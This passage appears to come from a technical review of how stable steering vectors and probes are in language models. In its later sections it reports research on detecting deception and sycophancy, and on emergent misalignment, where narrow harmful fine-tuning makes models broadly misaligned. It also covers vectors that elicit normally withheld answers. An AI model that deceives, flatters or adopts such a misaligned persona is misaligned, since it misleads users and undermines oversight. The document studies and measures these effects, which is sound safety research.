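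Collecting more pairs would probably not help much with the least steerable behaviours. With 250 pairs, their vectors are already quite precise estimates of the mean difference, but the individual examples point in many directions, so the mean describes them poorly. Braun and colleagues' explanation is that no single direction represents these behaviours well, though they also mention that the examples may not bring out the behaviour consistently. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions in one model, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

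### Seven prompt formats, seven vectors

Braun also tested whether better prompts would give better vectors. Each of the seven prompt formats used one or more of three ingredients: an answer appended to the question, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples that show or avoid it. Braun trained a vector for each format and behaviour on 250 pairs and tested all of them on prompts in the same plain format.

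The cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The highest, from 0.61 to 0.86, were between formats that combined an appended answer with an instruction, worked examples or both. Vectors from formats without an appended answer had cosines of 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. Braun suggests that formats with and without an appended answer differ because, at the recorded token, the model has just read an answer in the first case and is about to produce one in the second.

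Sampling noise can't explain differences this large, since two samples of 250 pairs in the same format would give nearly the same vector. Each format has its own mean difference, as direct and disguised harmful requests do. Braun and colleagues add that with only 5 to 30 examples, the variation within each format hides the differences between formats.

The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly. Every format moved the model towards the desired behaviour on average, and none was consistently best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. Agreement on individual prompts was much weaker, and for some pairs of formats the correlation was negative, meaning that one vector tended to work well on the prompts where the other worked badly. Similar average performance therefore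 does not show that two vectors have the same effect.

The formats also differed in how fast their vectors converged. With an instruction and no appended answer, ten pairs were enough, for most behaviours, to produce a vector whose cosine with the 500-pair reference was above 0.95. A likely reason is that every example uses the same pair of contrasting instructions, so every difference contains the same contrast. These vectors did not steer better than the others. A vector that converges to the effect of one particular instruction may also not transfer to another wording.

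### Probes trained on separate samples

Wehner and Fritz (2025) found the lowest agreement, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained ten logistic probes to detect toxic responses from the language model Gemma-3-1B. Every probe had the same layer, training procedure and penalty, but a different set of 500 examples. The cosines between the probes ranged from about 0.17 to 0.33, with a mean of 0.25.

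In over a thousand dimensions, these cosines are well above the chance level of 1/√d, but the probes are still nearly perpendicular. Wehner and Fritz suggest, among other reasons, that the probes converged to different local minima. That explanation doesn't fit their method, because a penalised logistic regression has only one minimum for each sample. If training converged, the disagreement must come from the samples.

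There are several plausible reasons why Braun's vectors agreed far better than Wehner and Fritz's probes with half as many pairs. The two answers in each of Braun's pairs follow the same question, so subtracting their activations cancels much of what is specific to the topic. Wehner and Fritz's examples are separate responses to unrelated comments. Only about 23% of the model's responses were toxic, so unless the researchers balanced the classes, each probe had little more than 100 toxic examples. A logistic probe also needs more data because it has to learn how activations vary within each class as well as where the two means are. Wehner and Fritz compared probes at only one sample size, so their result doesn't show how quickly agreement would improve with more examples.

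Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concepts, including care, fairness and loyalty, on activations from the language model OLMo-2 1B. Each probe used 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, for a total of 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions. To test each direction's stability, the study drew 32 pairs with replacement from the original 32, retrained the probe, and measured the cosine between the new direction and the original. It repeated this bootstrap 200 times for each concept and layer, and counted a direction as stable if the mean cosine was above 0.8.

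In the first six layers, the mean cosines were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80. In the remaining ten they were above 0.8, apart from one at 0.792. Accuracy depended much less on the layer. Every concept reached 100% on held-out sentences in at least one layer, and no probe fell below 87.5%, though the test sets had at most 16 sentences.

A bootstrap resample reuses the original data, so a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 is not comparable with the toxicity probes' 0.25. On average, a resample contains about 20 of the 32 original pairs, some of them more than once. In an extreme case, the 32 paired differences are equally long and all perpendicular to one another, so they have no common direction. The average of a resample would still have a cosine of about 0.71 with the average of the full set. For a maximum-margin classifier, which ignores repeated examples, the cosine between the two directions would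 be about 0.80. A fresh set of 32 pairs would give a direction perpendicular to the original one.

The moral probes classified unseen sentences almost perfectly, so they evidently capture a real distinction. But a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 is too lenient a threshold to show that another 32 pairs would give a similar direction. For a difference of means in many dimensions, it corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.44 between directions from separate samples of the same size. The probes in this study may not follow this relationship exactly, but their bootstrap samples also share examples, which raises the cosine. Training probes on separate halves of the data would test more directly whether new examples give a similar direction.

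### Why accuracy can be stable when the vector isn't

A probe's training loss depends on its weight vector w only through the scores w·h of the training examples. With 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions, w can change along at least 1,984 dimensions without affecting any of those scores, so the training data don't determine w along them. A penalty on the length of w sets it to zero along all of those dimensions, but another 64 examples would leave a different set undetermined.

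The disagreement between samples is estimation noise if the activations vary in every dimension, because more examples of the same kind then constrain more dimensions. A single sample leaves some dimensions unconstrained, which looks like non-identifiability. But if the activations never vary along some dimension, no amount of such data will determine w there.

A probe can classify well even when its direction has a large error. Suppose activations have 2,048 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the two class means are 6 apart. With 32 examples per class, the standard error of each coordinate of the difference of means is √(2/32) = 0.25. Over 2,048 coordinates, these errors form a vector of length 0.25 × √2,048 = 11.3, almost twice as long as the true difference.

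The estimated direction therefore has a cosine of only 0.47 with the true one, and two estimates from separate samples have a cosine of about 0.22. Each estimate still has an AUROC of about 0.98, because its component along the true direction separates the classes, and its error is so small in each of the other coordinates that it adds little to the scores of new examples. With a hundred times as many examples, the cosine between two estimates would rise to 0.97, but AUROC could rise by only 0.02.

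The uneven variance of real activations makes accuracy an even poorer guide to the vector, as the perpendicular probes in the previous section illustrate.

A probe's starting weights can also affect its direction if it is trained without a penalty. Reblitz-Richardson trained the moral probes this way and tracked their directions at 37 checkpoints from the language model's training. In an early version, the probes' seed was not fixed, and the mean cosine between the directions for the six concepts clustered around 0.38 at some checkpoints and 0.28 at others. Fixing the seed removed this pattern but left the accuracy curve unchanged, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

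Studies that report stable accuracy therefore provide little evidence about directions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an answer is correct in 11 language models. AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97, with a spread of 0.01 to 0.04 for each model. That spread appears to come from splitting the questions into five folds, not from changing a seed. Any two of the training sets would then share three quarters of their questions, so the spread is probably smaller than it would be with fresh questions.

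Cho and colleagues also found that a detector needs few labels. On GPT-2, they classified each answer by whether its activation was closer to the mean for correct answers or the mean for incorrect ones. This reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. They report that 25 labels recover 90% of the AUROC obtained with all the data. Because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, 25 labels recover closer to 70% of the improvement over guessing.

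Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, trained each probe on the same 48 sentences with three different seeds. The probes tested whether language models represent who is to perform an action, as in "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was at most 0.064, or about three sentences, and no more than 0.052 in six of the seven models. Each accuracy is the best over all layers and combinations of tokens, so two seeds could score the same while relying on different layers. Lu and colleagues use the result to argue that luck in training doesn't explain why the probes outperform the models' own answers. Comparing accuracy is enough for that argument, even if the probes' directions differ.

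## Can different directions do the same job?

Braun's seven prompt formats gave different vectors that steered about equally well on average. Venkatesh and Kurapath offer a general reason to expect this. They argue that for any steering vector, infinitely many others have the same effect on the model's output, so one can't tell from the output which of them represents the concept. The mathematics is simple, but it's hard to check whether its conditions hold, and their experiments support a weaker claim.

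### The null-space argument

A language model's output at each position is a list of logits, one score for every token that could come next. If we add a small vector v to an activation, the logits change by approximately Jv. The Jacobian J is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each entry of the activation on each logit. The null space of J is the set of vectors n for which Jn = 0. For any small n in this set, adding v + n to the activation has approximately the same effect on the logits as adding v, because J(v + n) = Jv.

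For example, suppose that activations have three entries, there are two logits, and the rows of J are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The vector n = (1, −1, 1) is in the null space. The steering vector v = (1, 0, 0) raises the first logit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The vectors v − n = (0, 1, −1) and v − 2n = (−1, 2, −2) have the same effect, although the first is perpendicular to v and the second has a cosine of −0.33 with v. All three vectors have the same component perpendicular to the null space, (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which is also the shortest vector with this effect. The effect on the logits therefore determines only that component of the steering vector.

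The argument is harder to make for more than one prompt, because J changes with the prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt its rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). On that prompt, v has the same effect as before, but v − n has none. Only the zero vector is in both null spaces, so two vectors that have the same effect as each other on both prompts must be identical. For a large family of vectors to have the same effect on every prompt, the prompts' null spaces must overlap substantially.

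Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and assume that the overlap is large. To estimate its size, they count the dimensions in which activations vary noticeably across 200 prompts. They find about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treat the rest as null. They list as a limitation that a dimension in which activations rarely vary could still affect the output if someone pushed along it. Also, activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so the method would classify at least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's as null whatever the models computed.

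The argument also applies only to small interventions. With larger ones, the later layers no longer respond linearly, and a vector that had no effect at a small scale may start to have one.

### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim on both models with difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they drew ten random vectors of length 1 perpendicular to v. On 100 prompts, they steered with v alone and with v plus each random vector, and used trained classifiers to score the trait in the responses. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible.

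The average size of d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Chance alone would produce a d of about 0.11 between two independent samples of 100 scores, so these results are consistent with no difference. A larger set of 50 random vectors gave averages below 0.2 for most traits, but up to 0.29 for sentiment.

In a second experiment, they compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but |d| never exceeded about 0.25. In the most extreme case, two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in largely opposite directions but gave similar scores.

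These tests have several weaknesses. One is that the first experiment adds a vector of length 1, but Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of v. If v has length 5, the addition turns it by only 11 degrees, so a change in the scores would be surprising. Sadeghi and Becker report that activations two layers earlier in the same Llama model have a length of about 10, so v could easily be several units long.

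It is also unclear how much v itself changed the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the trait scores at strengths from 0 to 3 but report no effect size for v compared with no steering. Two vectors with no effect would pass every one of these tests. The signs of the principal components are arbitrary, and reversing a vector should reverse a small linear effect. If both vectors in each pair had changed the trait substantially, some of the ten pairs should have moved it in opposite directions. None did, which suggests that many of the effects were weak.

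An appendix reports a better test, in which the perpendicular vector is as long as v. If that vector were in the null space, adding it would not change the logits, but it moved them 54% to 105% as far as v had moved them from their unsteered values.

Venkatesh and Kurapath read this test differently. They compare the distance with a second one, between the logits when they steer with v and the logits when they steer with an unrelated random vector of the same length. The first distance was only 0.47 to 0.73 times the second, which they take as support for equivalence. However, the ratio would be below 1 even if the model had no null space, because replacing v with another vector removes one effect and adds another, whereas adding a vector to v only adds one. If we assume that the effects of v and the random vector are perpendicular, we can calculate the second distance from the other measurements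 with Pythagoras's theorem, and the result is within about 15% of the measured distance in all ten cases.

The classifier scores can stay the same while the logits change because the scores measure so little of the output. Let g be the gradient of the average trait score with respect to the steering vector. Adding a small vector v changes the score by about g·v, so the score stays nearly unchanged if v is perpendicular to g. In Llama, 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions are perpendicular to g. This holds whether or not J has a null space, and differences between prompts don't affect it because g is already an average over them. Many directions are therefore almost certain to give the same average trait score. These experiments don't establish the much stronger claim that many directions give the same output on every prompt. The difference matters in practice because two vectors with equal effects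 on politeness could have quite different side effects.

Different directions can have the same effect, but that doesn't make a difference of means unstable. It is a statistic of the activations, and in Braun's experiments it stabilized as he added pairs.

### Eight hundred perpendicular vectors

Many different directions can produce the same behaviour in one model. In a 2024 experiment cited in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), over 800 mutually perpendicular steering vectors each made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer ordinary questions with computer code.

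The search began with a vector of length 7 that had this effect when added at layer 8. The experimenter recorded the activations it produced at layer 16, averaged over tokens, and trained a new layer-8 vector by gradient descent to reproduce them. After every training step, the procedure removed any component along the vectors already found, so the new one stayed perpendicular to them. Repeating this gave 1,558 vectors before their lengths shrank to zero. Roughly the first 800 produced code, mostly in Python. Later ones increasingly led to refusals or answers the model would normally withhold.

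The new vectors had to be much longer than the original, with lengths of around 20. When the experimenter shortened some of them to length 7, those vectors stopped working. The directions are therefore interchangeable only if we ignore how long each vector must be to work.

One explanation is that the layers in between turn different inputs into the same downstream effect. In a follow-up check, the layer-16 activations under different code vectors were very similar, while those under random vectors were not. But training optimised the code vectors for this similarity, so the check confirms that the optimisation worked but doesn't explain why so many solutions exist.

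Another explanation is that only one direction matters and every vector has a small component along it. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. If 800 perpendicular vectors have equal cosines with the effective direction, each cosine can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would have a component of up to 0.7 along that direction. The original vector would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component. This is possible, since nobody had optimised that vector for efficiency.

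This second account predicts that random vectors would produce code more often than seems plausible. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the effective direction has a typical size of 0.022, so about one random vector in 18 would have a cosine above 0.035 and should also produce code at length 20. Testing a few hundred random vectors of that length would show whether this happens. Also, averages of the code vectors worked only after rescaling, which a purely linear account doesn't predict.

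Other suggestions were that the model stores common concepts redundantly, or that the vectors push activations far outside their normal range. The vectors' greater lengths fit the second suggestion. Whatever the explanation, the experiment shows that a search constrained to find perpendicular solutions can find hundreds of them, but not that ordinary training runs would end up at different ones.

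### What separate training runs find

Few papers seem to directly compare gradient-trained steering vectors from different seeds, but *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) does. Its vectors make a language model treat an invented name as something it has already learned, such as "City 12345" as London or "abcdef" as division by four. Five training runs with different seeds, which presumably changed both the starting vector and the data order, produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

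In this task, an obvious alternative to training a vector is to subtract the activations for the invented name from those for the real concept. In early layers the resulting vector also works well, but the trained vectors had low cosine similarity with it too, so they don't look like noisy estimates of it.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) shows more clearly where such differences come from, though in image generators. It describes steering vectors trained to reproduce the improvement from reinforcement learning. On a task that rewards legible text in images, one vector was trained starting from zero and another starting from a precomputed vector. They produced nearly the same improvement, but the cosine similarity between them was only 0.33.

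The second fit stayed close to its starting point, with a cosine of 0.97 between the two. But the change made by training had a cosine of 0.90 with the first fit's final vector. Both runs had therefore learned nearly the same direction, and most of the difference between their final vectors was left over from the start. Similarly, in the flat valley described earlier, gradient descent never changes the component that has no effect on the loss. When runs start from large vectors, comparing the changes may be more informative than comparing the final vectors. When they start near zero, the two comparisons are almost the same.

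*Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained vectors for mathematical reasoning at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found similar performance at each. It then measured the average shift that each vector caused in the model's final layer. Excluding the shift from the last layer's vector, all pairwise cosines were at least 0.75. The shifts still formed two clusters, one for earlier and one for later layers, and further tests suggested that the vectors relied on different mechanisms. The effects therefore converge downstream in this case too, but only partly.

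Similar directions don't guarantee an effect either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed steering vectors from several kinds of cue in the prompt. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors had cosine similarities between 0.30 and 0.64, far above chance, but steering with them had no measurable effect on behaviour.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

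If many directions can do a job, some may still do it better than others. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for two jobs, detecting a concept and steering towards it, along a continuous family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ_W is the covariance of activations within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the direction is Δμ. As λ shrinks, the formula gives less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely, and the direction approaches the Fisher discriminant. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the Fisher discriminant was 31 degrees from Δμ. Setting λ to the average within-class variance gives a direction 17 degrees from Δμ.

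The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness examples were true and false answers to questions, and the goal of steering was to widen the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong one. The sentiment examples were positive and negative reviews, and the goal was to make positive words more likely.

A direction can appear to steer better just because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore measured how much each intervention changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences, and compared all directions at the same amount of change.

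In all three models, detection was best when λ was about the average within-class variance, or up to three times that for sentiment. AUROC was then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions much closer to the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten layers of each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the difference of means didn't steer at all.

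How well the best probe steered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction did 27% to 56% better. But the sentiment probes used long extracts from reviews, while steering used short ones. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two of the three models, but the best probe and the best steering direction were still different.

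Directions near the best probes had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with Δμ. To test whether this could explain why these directions steer less well, Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the component along Δμ has any effect. For example, if a direction has a cosine of 0.25 and can be applied 1.5 times as strongly as Δμ for the same side effect, it should have 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 38% of the effect of Δμ. Across the whole family of directions, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00. The match was less exact in Gemma, where the direction at the average variance had 64% of the effect of Δμ on truthfulness instead of the predicted 33%.

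This is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost any change to a steering vector is harmless. At a fixed side effect, turning the vector away from Δμ usually removed a good part of the steering effect. Directions that work equally well are easiest to find when neither steering strength nor side effects are limited.

### Carrying directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. They fitted a linear map from model A's activations to model B's on 12,800 texts unrelated to either concept, and another map from B's to A's.

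Probes and steering vectors convert from A to B by different rules. Suppose B's first coordinate is always twice A's and its second coordinate is the same. A steering vector of (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 1) in B. But a probe of (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because it has to give corresponding activations the same score. In general, the map from A to B converts a steering vector, and the transpose of the map from B to A converts a probe. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors, the probes lost nearly all of their ability to detect the concept.

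With the correct rules, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Carried differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect. In 11 of 12 cases, they kept a smaller share than the corresponding probe. This comparison probably favors the probes, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. Measured by the separation between the classes, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was still more than the differences of means kept in 9 of 12 cases. The maps fitted the concept texts much worse than unrelated text, which could explain part of the loss in steering. The 12 cases are not independent, because they come from only three models and two concepts.

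Some carried vectors steered well even though they did not point in the same direction as the target's own vector. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's difference of means, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. For a third concept, whether the model can answer a factual question, Qwen's vector had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own. It still increased the share of uncertain wrong answers that Gemma replaced with "I don't know" by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own vector and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect.

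This is probably because much of Gemma's difference of means neither detects the concept nor steers towards it. Its AUROC for sentiment was only 0.63. With a smaller λ, which discounts the most variable dimensions, the carried directions and Gemma's own had positive cosines, up to 0.50 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen. This is more convincing evidence than the random additions that a direction can have large components with little effect on the concept, because the vectors here clearly had an effect. It also shows that a difference of means can be estimated precisely and still consist mostly of irrelevant variation.

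### Five probes for three behaviours

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared five probes for each of three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes. Two probes used difference of means and two used logistic regression, with one of each pair using the last relevant token and the other using all relevant tokens. The fifth was a logistic probe that learned how much weight to give each token.

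The table shows each probe's AUROC on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on and on a different kind: role-played lies for deception, real conversations for high stakes, and arithmetic for sycophancy.

| Probe | Deception: same kind | Role-play | High stakes: same kind | Real conversations | Sycophancy: same kind | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
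| Difference of means, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Logistic, last token | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Logistic, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Logistic, learned weights | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

On familiar examples of deception, four of the probes were almost perfect, so those results gave no basis for choosing between them. On role-played lies, the same four ranged from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.71. The probe that scored 0.55 had beaten the last-token difference of means on familiar examples. As with the perpendicular probes earlier, agreement on one dataset did not carry over to another.

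Bajwa and Poesio then steered with the three probes that use more than the last token. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 moved the average example without the behaviour to the average example with it. To measure success, they asked the model whether the steered transcript showed the behaviour. A score of 0 meant steering had not changed the model's answer, and 1 meant it had closed the gap between the two kinds of transcript.

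On familiar deception examples at strength 2, the difference of means scored 1.53, the probe with learned weights 0.56 and ordinary logistic regression 0.13. The order was the same for high stakes. For sycophancy, the probe with learned weights steered best, probably because the relevant information is concentrated in the last word of the reply and averaging over all tokens dilutes it. The last-token difference of means detected sycophancy best on both datasets, but Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with it, so they may have left out the strongest candidate.

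Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated 24 steered responses for each setting from 1 to 10. The differences mostly disappeared in these ratings. On the role-play scenarios, unsteered responses averaged 6.7 for deceptiveness, and responses steered at strength 2 averaged 6.7, 7.0 and 7.1 for the three directions. The directions look interchangeable here only because none of them had much effect on what the model wrote.

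## Do directions agree when the model itself is retrained?

Most of the comparisons so far were between directions found in the same model in different ways. Retraining changes the model too, and whether we can compare directions from two models depends on where the models started. A fine-tuned model largely keeps the coordinates of the checkpoint (a saved set of weights) it started from, while models pretrained from different random weights each develop their own coordinates.

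### Shared and unshared coordinates

Suppose that the first coordinate of model A's activations represents a concept and the second represents text length, so the concept direction is (1, 0). Model B does the same computation but rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B. Its later layers correct for the rotation, so the two models give identical outputs. B's concept direction is (0, 1), so the raw cosine between the two directions is zero. If B had rotated its activations by 180 degrees, the cosine would be −1, because the cosine in this example depends only on the rotation.

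Averaging the raw directions is no better. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). In A, this measures half the concept plus half the length, and in B it measures half the concept minus half the length.

To compare the directions, we can run the same texts through both models and fit a map from A's activations to B's. If one text gives (3, 1) in A and (−1, 3) in B, and another gives (2, −1) in A and (1, 2) in B, only one matrix fits both. It turns A's direction into (0, 1), which has a cosine of 1 with B's direction. With real models, we need more texts than an activation has entries, because with fewer texts some matrix usually fits perfectly whatever the models compute. As described earlier, Sadeghi and Becker's linear maps preserved most of the probes' performance even between model families, though less of the steering effect.

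Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and adds an update to some of the weight matrices. Each update is the product of two thin matrices. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) applied an SAE trained only on the original Qwen3-1.7B to fine-tuned versions of it. The SAE reconstructed their activations as well as the original model's, which would not happen if fine-tuning had rotated the space. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) likewise reports alignment scores above 0.8 between successive training stages of one model, but only limited alignment between model families.

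### Different harmful datasets, one direction?

The closest comparisons of directions across fine-tuned models come from work on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared the directions behind this behaviour in models trained on different harmful datasets. Nadaf (2026) summarises their results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The difference-of-means directions for misalignment had pairwise cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Soligo and colleagues also ablated a direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, which changes an activation h to h − (v·h)v, where v is the direction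 scaled to length 1. Ablating one model's layer-24 direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at layer 24 alone reduced them to 4%. Ablating the same direction in models trained on other data removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

All of these models are LoRA fine-tunes of the same released checkpoint, so their convergence doesn't show that separately pretrained models would represent misalignment in the same way.

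Nadaf's experiments suggest why a shared starting point could matter so much. Before harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the two sets of activations gave a small subspace. Removing it from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. Adding it to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

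If fine-tuning relies on a structure that the checkpoint already has, different datasets could easily lead to similar directions. But the experiment has a serious confound. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task, so the model may have lost the ability to play a bad character at all.

Other evidence from models fine-tuned from one checkpoint supports the same conclusion. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) by how far each one shifted activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Copying those heads' outputs from one model into another recovered 59% to 119% of the effect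 that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. Copying vectors directly makes sense only because the models share coordinates. However, the transfer test used nine prompts, and the medical model had written all the answers.

### When one of the datasets is code

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the directions converge only when the datasets have a similar format. The bad medical advice and risky financial advice datasets both consist of answers to people asking for help, while the insecure-code dataset consists of completed programs. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also rewrote the bad medical advice dataset and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, keeping the content the same. The table gives the cosines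 between directions from models with the same base.

| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
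| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The fifth row is the most informative because its two datasets have the same medical content and differ only in format. Their directions had a cosine of 0.46, well below the 0.80 between directions from two conversational datasets on quite different topics.

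Li and colleagues then ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered that rate to 1.30%. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

This contradicts the idea that a single direction controls misalignment in every fine-tune of a checkpoint. It is less clear what the insecure-code direction represents. Ablating v and ablating −v are the same operation, so the increase doesn't mean that the direction points the opposite way. The insecure-code direction has a cosine close to zero with the medical direction, so ablating it leaves the medical direction almost intact. The insecure-code direction may partly separate code from prose, or carry something that had been suppressing misaligned answers. The score counts only answers that are both misaligned and coherent,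 so an ablation could also raise the score by making misaligned answers more coherent. Ablating random directions would show how unusual the increase is.

Estimation noise could also explain some of the low cosines. Li and colleagues note that earlier work found insecure code less effective at causing misalignment than the advice datasets, which leaves fewer misaligned answers to average. Comparing directions computed from separate halves of one model's answers would show how much this noise lowers the cosines.

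Nadaf's result suggests that code and advice can share a structure if the method controls for the text. Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, one of them code, using identical responses on both sides of each contrast. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008. Nadaf used a different model, before any harmful fine-tuning, so the result doesn't refute Li and colleagues. But it fits Braun's finding that changing only the prompt format changes the difference of means.

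Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six datasets and computed each model's difference of means between harmful and harmless responses. The cosines between the medical, financial and sports models' directions were 0.65 to 0.81. The directions from the models trained on bad legal and security advice had a cosine of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical model's. Logistic probes for harmful responses also performed above chance in all 30 transfers from one model to another, without a fitted map between the models.

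Models with similar directions still behaved differently. When asked which of two descriptions fitted them, the medical, financial and sports models chose the description of a misaligned AI system in at least 96% of trials, while the legal and security models always chose the aligned one. Harmful and harmless text probably already differed in similar ways in the original Qwen model. Weckauff and colleagues compared only the fine-tuned models with one another, so we can't tell from their cosines how much of the agreement fine-tuning created.

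### Changing only the seed

All of these comparisons are between directions obtained with different datasets. No published study seems to compare misalignment directions from fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed, so the closest evidence concerns other properties of the models.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on examples of function calling with several seeds, which changed both the starting weights of the LoRA update and the data order. Using SAEs trained on the original model, they recorded which features in layers 14 and 22 tended to be active together, and kept the 10,000 strongest links between the two layers for each model. They defined the distance between two models as the share of their combined links that appeared on only one model's list. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other.

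We can estimate from this how much of the change is reproducible. If every run changes one common set of links plus some that no other run changes, the distance between two runs includes the changes unique to each. Those unique changes then account for about 0.018 of each run's distance of 0.059 from the original, and roughly 70% of the change would be common to all runs. The same calculation gives only about half for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Someone who compares a single fine-tuned model with its original would therefore attribute much run-specific change to the training data. Rebuilding the list of links on another type of GPU also changed it about as much as changing the seed did.

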